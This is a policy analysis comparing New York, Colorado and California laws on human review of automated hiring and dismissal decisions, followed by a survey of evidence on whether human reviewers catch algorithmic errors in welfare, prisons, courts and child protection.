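A Medicare Advantage insurer must involve a clinician in every medical denial, whether or not software played a part. Laws on hiring software, by contrast, mostly apply only when the software contributed enough to the decision, so an employer may be able to avoid a law by adding a person to the process. Employers can easily do this under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers tools that issue a score, classification or recommendation and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer using such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

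### How New York's employers ruled themselves out

The rules of the city department that enforces the law define narrowly when a tool substantially assists or replaces discretion. A tool does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose a company's software scores a job applicant 41 out of 100. A recruiter sees the score, reads the applicant's CV for a minute and rejects him. New York City's Local Law 144 does not apply if company policy gives the score 30 per cent of the weight, and experience and education 35 per cent each. Nobody outside the company can check whether the recruiter followed those weights, and even the recruiter may not know.

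For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, since some may not have used an automated hiring tool and others may have decided that their recruiters kept enough discretion to be exempt. The law leaves that judgement to the employer, so an outsider can't tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the rules.

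The city department that regulates these tools received only two complaints about them in two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. Few complaints are to be expected, because applicants who get no notice have no reason to think that software scored them. The department also checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems.

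### Colorado's law of 2024

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 had a trigger that was much harder to avoid. It covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision about a person, such as one on a job, a loan or housing. According to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Bias*, an AI output met this test if it assisted in making the decision and was *capable* of altering the outcome. The recruiter's score of 41 could have altered the outcome, regardless of how much weight the recruiter gave it.

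The Colorado AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review if that was "technically feasible". An employer can nearly always find someone to read a CV, so this condition would have excused very few employers from human review.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with stated reservations and urged legislators to "fine tune" it before it took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to 30 June 2026. After a federal lawsuit, the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the Act that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. By then the Colorado General Assembly had replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Polis signed in May 2026 and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and focuses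 on notice, explanation, correction of data and human review.

### "Materially influence"

Colorado's SB 26-189 applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a negligible ("de minimis") factor and affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. Clerical and trivial uses don't count. *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, points out that the law has no general exception for employers whose staff review each output.

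The statute also defines the human review that a rejected applicant can request. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and have enough information to understand what the output means and where it goes wrong. The statute also requires a reviewer who "does not default to the system output", which is a firmer rule on automation bias than the EU AI Act's requirement of awareness.

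It was less clear how an employer could show that an output had *not* influenced a decision. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) put forward two possible standards. Both presumed influence if the decision-maker saw a score or ranking of the person, or used it to screen information, and the decision agreed with it. They differed on what would rebut the presumption:

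- Under the first, an output was negligible only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". An employer could show that the decision-maker had recorded a judgement before seeing the score, had never seen it, had decided against it, or had applied a fixed criterion such as a minimum grade average.
- Under the second, an output could be negligible if other information played a significantly larger role. An employer could show that someone with authority and expertise had independently reviewed substantial other information, and that it supported the decision.

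A recruiter who saw the score of 41, read the CV carefully and agreed with the score would have had trouble under the first standard, because nobody can tell whether she would have rejected the applicant without it. Under the second standard, her employer could have avoided the law fairly easily. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) also said that the second standard would make it easier for companies to claim the law didn't cover them.

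The securities industry group SIFMA (2026) opposed the first standard, arguing that it disregarded independent human judgement, although the draft listed such judgement among the factors to consider. The technology association CCIA (2026) asked the state to exempt general-purpose AI tools wherever a human "retains full decision authority", even if that person refers to the output. This would have recreated New York's loophole, since almost every recruiter has full authority on paper. The consumer and privacy groups EPIC, CFA and Fairplay (2026) pressed for stronger rules, and EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified at the public hearing on 26 October.

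### The presumption in the adopted rules

The department adopted its rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Under Rule 6.2, the state presumes that a rank, score, classification or recommendation materially influenced a decision if the deployer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". As quoted, the rule no longer requires the decision to agree with the score for the presumption to arise, but a decision that went against the score is one kind of evidence that can rebut the presumption.

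An employer can also rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and had the authority, expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. This is close to the second, looser standard, but the August version of that standard had no condition about time.

In Rule 6.3's hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it if the manager can provide evidence of the review. If the manager simply hires the top-ranked candidate, the employer has nothing to rebut the presumption with.

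For the applicant with 41 points, the company would have to show that one minute was enough time and that the recruiter used it to form her own view. It might be able to show this for an obviously unqualified applicant, but not for people whose applications nobody opened. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), the rules also cover outputs that an employer uses to filter or narrow what the decision-maker considers. If a tool picks 100 of 2,000 applicants for interview, careful interviews may mean that the law does not apply to the decisions about those 100, but it would still apply to the other 1,900.

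An employer in Colorado can therefore still avoid the law by adding a person to the decision process, but the employer has to prove that the person plays a real part in the decision. In the 2021 Amsterdam case, the burden of proof had in effect fallen on Uber's drivers.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* criticized the state's definitions as broader than California's or the EU's, and the Chamber later asked the department to narrow the presumption. An employer can see a score without relying on it, since a strong candidate may get a high score and also give the best interview. If an employer argues that it didn't rely on the score and loses, it has not broken the law. It only has to meet the requirements for covered employers, starting with a public notice and an explanation to rejected applicants within 30 days. Many companies will probably find this cheaper than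 documenting that every decision was independent, and applicants would then get explanations without anyone having to determine what influenced the recruiter.

A successful rebuttal by the employer also disadvantages applicants, much as under Article 22 of the GDPR. A rejected applicant loses both the explanation and the second review, even though the recruiter looked at his score.

### Review "to the extent commercially reasonable"

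A covered applicant who is rejected can ask for a human review. The employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and under the adopted rules AI "may not assist" the reviewer. This prevents the score used in the original decision from also determining the outcome of the review. The ban may also rule out some harmless help, such as software that finds the disputed passage in a long file.

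The employer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The test in the 2024 Act was technical feasibility, so the change lets an employer refuse because of cost. SIFMA wanted an express right to refuse to reassess high-volume decisions, including "employment application denials", when doing so would be commercially unreasonable, as long as the rejection letter gave the criteria behind the denial. But people are least likely to have looked at those decisions the first time. As in Brazil, the cost depends on how many people ask. If 5 per cent of 1,900 rejected applicants asked and each review took 20 minutes, one recruiter could finish in about four days.

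The adopted rules make it harder to refuse a human review than SIFMA had hoped. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists relevant factors that include the potential harm to the person, the cost of the review, and whether the company has qualified staff. A company that refuses must support its decision with specific evidence. An employer could perhaps refuse a review for a weekend job it has already filled, but could hardly refuse one for the dismissal of an employee of ten years.

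Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he acts, but not if the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the new work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. The department has announced that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on the Chamber's behalf that such a statement isn't binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

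A court may give companies some of that time. The AI company xAI is challenging the Act and, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask a federal judge to block it. Under an order in that case, the attorney general may not enforce the Act until 14 days after the judge rules on the request. The rules become final 20 days after publication.

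### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulations, which also apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027, cover fewer systems than originally proposed. The California Privacy Protection Agency's November 2024 draft covered technology that replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it, including by producing a score that a human reviewer used as a key factor.

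Businesses objected strongly. Some commenters thought the definition could cover spreadsheets, calculators and any tool that merely assists a person, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution. CalChamber (2025), the state's main employers' association, argued that the agency had exceeded its legal authority with "over 45 pages of sweeping ADMT regulations". In 2025 the agency removed "substantially facilitate" from the definition.

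The final regulations cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Under the definition quoted in Taft's *Reminder* (2026), human involvement means that a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

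These conditions closely resemble the evidence that rebuts Colorado's presumption. But California has no presumption, so the agency would presumably have to find out what the recruiter did before it could act. The definition doesn't mention time or forbid the reviewer from defaulting to the score. A trained recruiter who looks at the 41, reads the CV for a minute and could have shortlisted the applicant may well count as involved. If so, the employer owes the applicant nothing under these regulations, while in Colorado it would have to produce evidence. CCIA cited California's threshold as a model when it asked Colorado to narrow its own.

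If nobody reads an applicant's CV, California's regulations apply, provided that the employer is large enough or handles enough personal data. The applicant is entitled to notice before the employer uses an automated hiring tool and to an explanation of how the tool treated their data. In general, the business must also let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. But Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that neither is required for a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job, if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An applicant rejected by software alone may therefore have no right to human review.

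### "Solely" and "primarily" in SB 947

Californian unions wanted a rule on dismissals that an employer couldn't satisfy just by having a manager sign. State senator Jerry McNerney's first attempt, SB 7, passed in September 2025. It banned employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and required a human review if the system was the primary basis for the decision. Governor Newsom vetoed it that October, complaining that it "imposes unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous ...".

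McNerney then introduced SB 947. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 947* (2026) lists it as a proposal of the California Federation of Labor Unions. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) notes that SB 7 would have required advance notice to workers of which systems their employer used, while SB 947 requires notice only after a decision has affected them.

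The new Act keeps the words "solely" and "primarily". An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with other information. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. In practice the corroboration requirement matters more, because an employer that has corroborated a recommendation to dismiss is no longer relying solely on the system, and one that hasn't is breaking the law whether it relied on the system solely or primarily.

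The more important distinction is between relying primarily on a system and relying on it to a lesser degree. The California Legislature's *SB 947* describes an earlier version of the bill, which required "an independent investigation" whenever an employer used an output "to assist" in such a decision. Under the signed Act, a company that treats a productivity score as one of several considerations can argue that it has no duty to corroborate the score. The word "primarily" therefore lets employers avoid this duty much as they can in New York, though a company that does so needs other grounds for the dismissal. California courts will probably have to interpret "primarily", as European courts have had to interpret "solely".

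In a hypothetical case, software recommends that an employer dismiss a warehouse worker after her scanner was idle for 90 minutes in one week. A conveyor belt was broken for most of that time, but the system doesn't record this. Her supervisor reads the recommendation, finds two earlier warnings about idle time in her personnel file, and agrees.

| Law | Does it apply? | What the worker gets |
|---|---|---|
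| New York City, Local Law 144 | No, it covers only hiring and promotion | Nothing |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Yes, unless the employer proves that the supervisor made a real, independent review | An explanation, a way to correct wrong data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| California, privacy regulations | No, if the supervisor understood the output, analysed it with other relevant information and could reject it | If they apply, notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or a human appeal |
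| California, SB 947 | Yes, if the employer relied primarily on the software | Corroboration before the dismissal, then a written notice and, on request, a description of her data |

The result under SB 947 depends on what counts as corroboration. A later analysis by the California Legislature lists managers' evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews, any one of which can be enough. A colleague, if interviewed, would have mentioned the conveyor belt. The personnel file seems to support the software, but if the same software generated the two earlier warnings, the supervisor has only checked the software against itself. A regulator could say that this is not corroboration, and the worker could point out that the output was incomplete, but she would have to learn of it first, and her notice arrives after she is dismissed.

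Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the union federation, summed up its case as "that bosses should have souls". Arguing for SB 7, McNerney had said that no safeguards stopped machines from unjustly depriving people of their livelihoods, Law360 reported. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer at the employment firm Ogletree Deakins, thought that the new laws "have teeth" but that it was unrealistic to make employers complete ten steps for each tool.

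The enforcement provisions of California's SB 947 are fairly weak. Only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the signed Act, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. The version that Crowell & Moring summarised earlier in the year would have let workers sue and claim punitive damages. Amazon once told The Verge that it had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year. It denied that its system dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override it. If a Californian warehouse dismissed as many people and broke SB 947 once each time, the maximum penalty would be $150,000.

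## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

Like most human-in-the-loop requirements, California's SB 947 depends on a reviewer noticing the software's mistakes, in this case wrong recommendations to dismiss someone. Researchers have studied whether reviewers do this in job centres, prisons, courts and child welfare offices, and in experiments with officials and professionals. Reviewers often miss the mistakes, and many of the changes they make replace a right answer with a wrong one. They have done much better in a few places, and comparing those with the others gives some idea of what a reviewer needs.

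### Forty-one policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents that call for human oversight of software in government. Of these, 23 were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten were manuals, policies and court rulings about risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. The documents took three approaches:

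- Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the software's output. All ten documents on risk scores are in this group.
- Seven, including guidance from the ICO, require "meaningful" human input.

Green argues that people can't do what any of these policies ask. A ban on solely automated decisions misses most of the systems that cause public anger, because in courts and child welfare an official already makes the final decision. Discretion helps only if officials can tell a good recommendation from a bad one, and most of the research Green reviews found that people do this badly. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The conditions for meaningful input don't solve the problem either, because automation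 bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output, and explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong.

A risk score can also change what people think about. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. A judge could disagree with the score and still think mostly about reoffending, paying less attention to the defendant's job or children.

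Part of the difficulty is that an agency typically adopts software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to find the software's errors. Green points out that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one's own.

Green also argues that these rules do harm by making faulty systems look safe and shifting the blame when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man over a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. The same chief had put the system's error rate at 96 per cent. Green thinks the people who chose to buy and sell such a system deserved more of the blame than the detective. Green sees a related mistake in *State v. Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court let judges consult a risk score but upheld Loomis's sentence because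 the sentence would have been the same without one. A judge has no reason to look at a score that may not change any sentence, and if it may, the court needed to settle its doubts about the score's accuracy first.

The survey covers what the 41 policies require, but it doesn't measure what happened under any of them. Its evidence about human behaviour comes from other studies, some of them with laypeople who had little to lose from a wrong answer. Evidence of the policies' effects has to come from offices where officials worked with the software every day.

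### Low override rates in Poland and Catalonia

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, based on 24 pieces of information such as age, disability and answers in an interview. The group determined what help a person could apply for, and the roughly 30 per cent in the bottom group got very little. Clerks could reject the result, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics suggested that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

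The clerks deferred to the software even though, in an official evaluation, 44 per cent of the job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent thought the system should change. This strongly suggests that much of the review was nominal, but the clerks' reasons and opinions are better evidence of that than the override rate.

Practice also varied between offices. In many, the computer's result determined the outcome, while in others clerks treated it as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted the outcome to what the unemployed person wanted. Clerks could also influence the result without overriding it. A person might give a long and complicated answer when asked about the main obstacle to finding work, and the clerk had to match it to one of 22 options. An override rate doesn't capture these choices. The government decided to abolish the system by the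 end of 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified the data the system used.

The override rate in Catalan prisons is nearly as low. Their tool, RisCanvi, dates from 2009 and estimates risks such as reoffending, self-harm and violence in prison. Staff consult it when they decide on temporary leave, transfers and parole. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes a justice department official as saying that the tool's result matched the final assessment "in 95% of cases, if not more". The Spanish magazine Telos, citing the newspaper *La Vanguardia*, reports that staff had contradicted the tool in about 2,900 of 89,638 uses, or 3.2 per cent.

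This rate is harder to interpret than Poland's. Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview each prisoner and rate up to 43 risk factors, which the software combines. About a hundred "validators" check the resulting scores. A validator who accepts a score therefore accepts colleagues' judgement as well as a formula. The tool may also be as good as the people who check it. Research reported by ICREA (2024), a Catalan research institution, found it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient.

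Dribia Data Research's audit of the tool, *Informe Tiresias* (2024), found that the full version of RisCanvi had rated 6.4 per cent of the people who did not go on to reoffend as high risk, and 81 per cent of those who did as medium or low risk. Whatever share of people reoffended, at least 6.4 per cent of the ratings turned out wrong, which is twice the share that staff contradicted. If the override rate was similar for these prisoners, staff corrected at most half of the wrong ratings, and probably far fewer. They were not necessarily careless, since nobody can foresee every new offence and anyone might have misjudged the same cases.

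More critically, Martínez Cristóbal, who studied RisCanvi and a Spanish police tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, argues that professionals set aside their own judgement because of automation bias and an official culture of caution. He also argues that the human oversight required by the EU AI Act is ineffective in practice. The Act's oversight rules don't apply yet, so this conclusion is a forecast, though the Catalan figures give it some support.

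### One thousand cases

Suppose that software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 of them wrong, an error rate of 5 per cent. A reviewer then looks at every decision. The result depends on two rates: the share *d* of the software's 50 mistakes that she detects, and the share *f* of its 950 correct decisions that she wrongly overrides. The number of wrong decisions that remain is

50 × (1 − *d*) + 950 × *f*.

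| What the reviewer does | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| Detects 20%, never wrongly overrides | 10 | 0 | 1% | 40 |
| Detects 20%, wrongly overrides 2% | 10 | 19 | 2.9% | 59 |
| Detects 60%, wrongly overrides 2% | 30 | 19 | 4.9% | 39 |
| Detects 60%, wrongly overrides 4% | 30 | 38 | 6.8% | 58 |
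| Detects 80%, wrongly overrides 10% | 40 | 95 | 13.5% | 105 |

The software makes 19 correct decisions for every mistake, so a reviewer reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the share of mistakes she catches is more than 19 times the share of correct decisions she wrongly overrides. The last reviewer in the table catches four out of five mistakes but wrongly overrides so many correct decisions that the number of wrong decisions more than doubles. The reviewer with an override rate of 4.9 per cent comes close to the software's error rate, but 39 claimants still get the wrong answer.

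If the software makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, an override rate of 1 per cent, like Poland's, means that clerks correct at most 10 of them. If it makes only 5, the same rate means that at least half of the overrides are wrong. An agency therefore can't judge the override rate without knowing how often the software is wrong. To measure how often a reviewer corrects mistakes and how often they override correct decisions, the agency needs cases where it already knows the right answer. One way to get such cases is to plant errors in files, as Spain's AI agency recommends.

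Review is more useful when the software is worse. If the software got 200 of the 1,000 claims wrong, a reviewer who detected 60 per cent of the mistakes and wrongly overrode 4 per cent of the correct decisions would cut the errors to 112. That is still more than twice as many errors as the better software makes without a reviewer. Green likewise concludes that if an agency expects its staff to override a system often, it should improve the system or stop using it.

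These calculations give every mistake equal weight. But a wrongful refusal can leave a family without rent money, while a wrongful payment costs the state a modest amount. A legislature could reasonably accept several wrongful payments to prevent one wrongful refusal, and might then want reviewers to override more often than the table alone would justify.

### Judges who override too much

Unlike the Polish clerks, American judges who use risk scores often override them. Green reports that in several places this raises detention rates, because judges frequently reject recommendations to release defendants before trial. Judges also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

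*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes research on bail in Kentucky that found two reasons why the racial gap widened after the state introduced a score. Judges in whiter counties followed its recommendations more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. In Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, judges tended to discount recommendations that were wrongly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were wrongly too low for violent offences.

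It is hard to know whether an override was right, because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. To address this, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used quasi-experimental methods in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* to compare judges' overrides in bail cases with the algorithm's recommendations. They estimated that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events.

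This complicates Green's conclusion, because some people evidently can correct the machine. But a law that gives a defendant the right to a human decision doesn't guarantee that one of the better judges will make it.

### Experiments with officials and professionals

An official who doesn't generally defer to software may still accept its advice when it fits a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in three Dutch experiments (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). In the first, 605 people were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. In the second, 904 people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being judged, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The 1,345 civil servants in the third showed no such pattern.

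The researchers suspected that the civil servants had become more alert after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. If it is right, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Participants whose system discriminated were as likely to follow its recommendations as those whose system was designed to be fair. Human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Choices made with the fair system were less biased by gender, although participants' own prejudices still affected those choices.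 In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override the system.

A recruiter who sees a qualified woman with a mediocre score cannot tell from her file that equally qualified men are scoring higher. Monitoring a system's results is probably a better safeguard against this kind of error than having a person review every decision.

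*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, provides the broadest evidence, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise.

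People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent, presumably because people who know birds well can also tell when to distrust the AI's answer.

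These experiments measured average accuracy, usually in short tasks, with older systems than those now on sale. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still prevent the few worst mistakes, which are what a legislature cares about most. But better software makes the finding more troubling for human review, because it leaves fewer tasks in which the person is more accurate than the software to begin with.

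*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on past records and lacked context. They seldom changed a decision to match the score. This is strong evidence that experienced staff don't always defer to the algorithm, but the transcripts can't show whether the children were better off.

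*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which people worked with AI over a longer period. Systems that gave direct answers, rather than helping people think, led people to rely on them more over time. When the systems later gave wrong answers, these people were less able to spot even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

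### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a software fault. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records to score, from 1 to 20, how likely a child is to be placed outside the home or to be the subject of another report. If the placement score was 18 or more, the screen labelled an investigation "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

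For some time the tool miscalculated some scores because database queries returned zeros in place of a history of contact with the authorities. Most of the errors were small, but some changed whether an investigation appeared as mandatory. De-Arteaga and her colleagues could therefore study errors that no ethics board would have allowed them to create on purpose. They later recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores the workers had seen.

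The workers did pay attention to the tool. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 per cent before its introduction to 71 per cent afterwards. But they did not follow it blindly:

- They investigated 66 per cent of the reports that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that carried the label by mistake.
- Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest.
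- When the true score called for a mandatory investigation, they were about as likely to investigate even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

The families' later outcomes suggest that these were good decisions. In the same 11 to 15 range, more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low received services, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The workers' adherence to the tool did not vary noticeably with neighbourhood poverty, and it did not widen the gap between Black and white children, whereas judges' overrides in Kentucky had widened racial gaps.

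The workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high, which they clearly corrected only at the top of the range. They still investigated more than half of the families wrongly labelled mandatory, and an unnecessary visit from child protection is frightening. The true score is also only a prediction, and nobody learned what happened in the homes that no one visited. Even so, a large group of real officials caught many of a machine's errors under ordinary working conditions. Green acknowledges the result in half a sentence and contrasts it with a study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse.

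### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department had long compared the income that benefit recipients reported with their annual tax records. If the figures didn't match, staff usually investigated before claiming any money back, for instance by asking an employer for pay records. From 2015, the scheme that became known as Robodebt automated most of this process and removed the staff who had done the checking. Software divided a person's annual income evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt, which the recipient then had to prove wrong.

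Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so the average could be badly misleading. If a student claimed benefits from July to December, then found a job and earned A$26,000 from January to June, the software would assume she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported no income. She would then appear to owe much of her benefit. The department had handled about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand, and at its peak the automated scheme handled that many in a week.

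The government conceded in November 2019 that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone. A federal judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed roughly A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Not every kind of human review would have prevented this. The method was wrong, so an employee who checked the arithmetic and signed each letter would have approved nearly all of the debts. The call to the employer had protected people because it produced the fortnightly figures that the tax records lacked. The American Computer Matching Act has required this sort of verification since 1988.

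### What the better reviewers had

De-Arteaga and colleagues give several reasons why the Allegheny workers may have done well. The workers heard the call and had time to check the county's records, which still contained the history that the faulty queries had missed. They had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the information without a score.

Access to independent information seems to matter most. The more accurate bail judges apparently had it, and so did the Australian staff who telephoned employers. The Polish clerks, however, had the unemployed person in front of them and still changed almost nothing. Reviewers also need time to consider the information, and the Cigna doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a claim.

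The clerks also had formal authority to override the software, as did the Allegheny workers. The Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's approval in the most serious cases, but they still declined to investigate a third of the reports labelled mandatory. The difference probably lay in what happened to people who used their authority. A Polish clerk who changed a result expected trouble, and a coordinator at naviHealth who departed from the predicted discharge dates missed a target. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may read about it in the newspaper, but will probably never hear about a harmless person who stayed in jail. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists expertise, training, support and "fitting intentions" among an overseer's needs. Intentions are hard to legislate for. Employers can at least stop rewarding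 the wrong ones, but Article 26 of the AI Act does not mention targets or pay.

Reviewers' skill is a longer-term problem. The call workers who caught the errors in 2016 and 2017 had practised without a score, and De-Arteaga's team wondered whether people hired later would do as well. Spatola's experiments suggest that they might not. Green lists one remedy among the more promising ideas, which is to have reviewers record a preliminary decision before they see the software's output. This takes longer, though, and organisations often buy the software to save time.

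Nobody has tested these conditions one at a time in a working office, and the cases differ in many other ways, including the country, the type of decision and the quality of the software. The list is a reasonable guide for designing a review process, but a legislature can't use it to determine how many minutes per file are enough.

### Green's alternative

Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before a government agency could use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to justify doing so in writing. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software was, and Green suggests police facial recognition as one. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. Reliable software could mostly handle decisions that need little judgement, where too much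 human involvement might make the results worse. People should keep making decisions that need a lot of judgement if the software is unreliable. In mixed cases people would also decide by default, unless research showed that the software helped them.

Under Green's proposal, an agency that planned to combine human judgment with an algorithm would have to test the combination, first on laypeople and then on staff like its own. It would publish a report, obtain approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring the system after launch. Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission before using surveillance technology.

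This would have helped in some of the cases above. Poland's labour ministry would have had to find out beforehand whether busy clerks would ever reject a profile. If Australia's government had published its averaging method for comment, somebody would surely have pointed out that casual workers don't earn the same amount every fortnight.

One objection is that laboratory tests may not predict how officials behave when a real child is at risk, a limitation De-Arteaga and her colleagues stress. Based on most of the experiments, a cautious county would have expected the Allegheny workers to fail. Another objection is that Green's default leaves more decisions to unaided people, who also make many mistakes. In the meta-analysis, people with AI did better on average than people without it. In Allegheny, the share of investigated families accepted for services rose from 18 to 21 per cent after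 the county introduced the tool. A rule that requires proof that software works, but not that existing practice does, could delay improvements like these.

Public approval has weaknesses too. Green admits that getting people to take part in such decisions is still an open problem, and unemployed people in the bottom group of a profiling system are unlikely to attend a council meeting. An agency could also shift blame to the council that approved its algorithm, just as Detroit's police chief shifted blame to a detective. Green asks for evidence that human oversight works but offers little evidence that democratic review produces better algorithms, though it would at least make clear who chose them. The proposal is also designed for governments. A bank or an insurer has no city council to ask, so a legislature would have to assign the review to a regulator.

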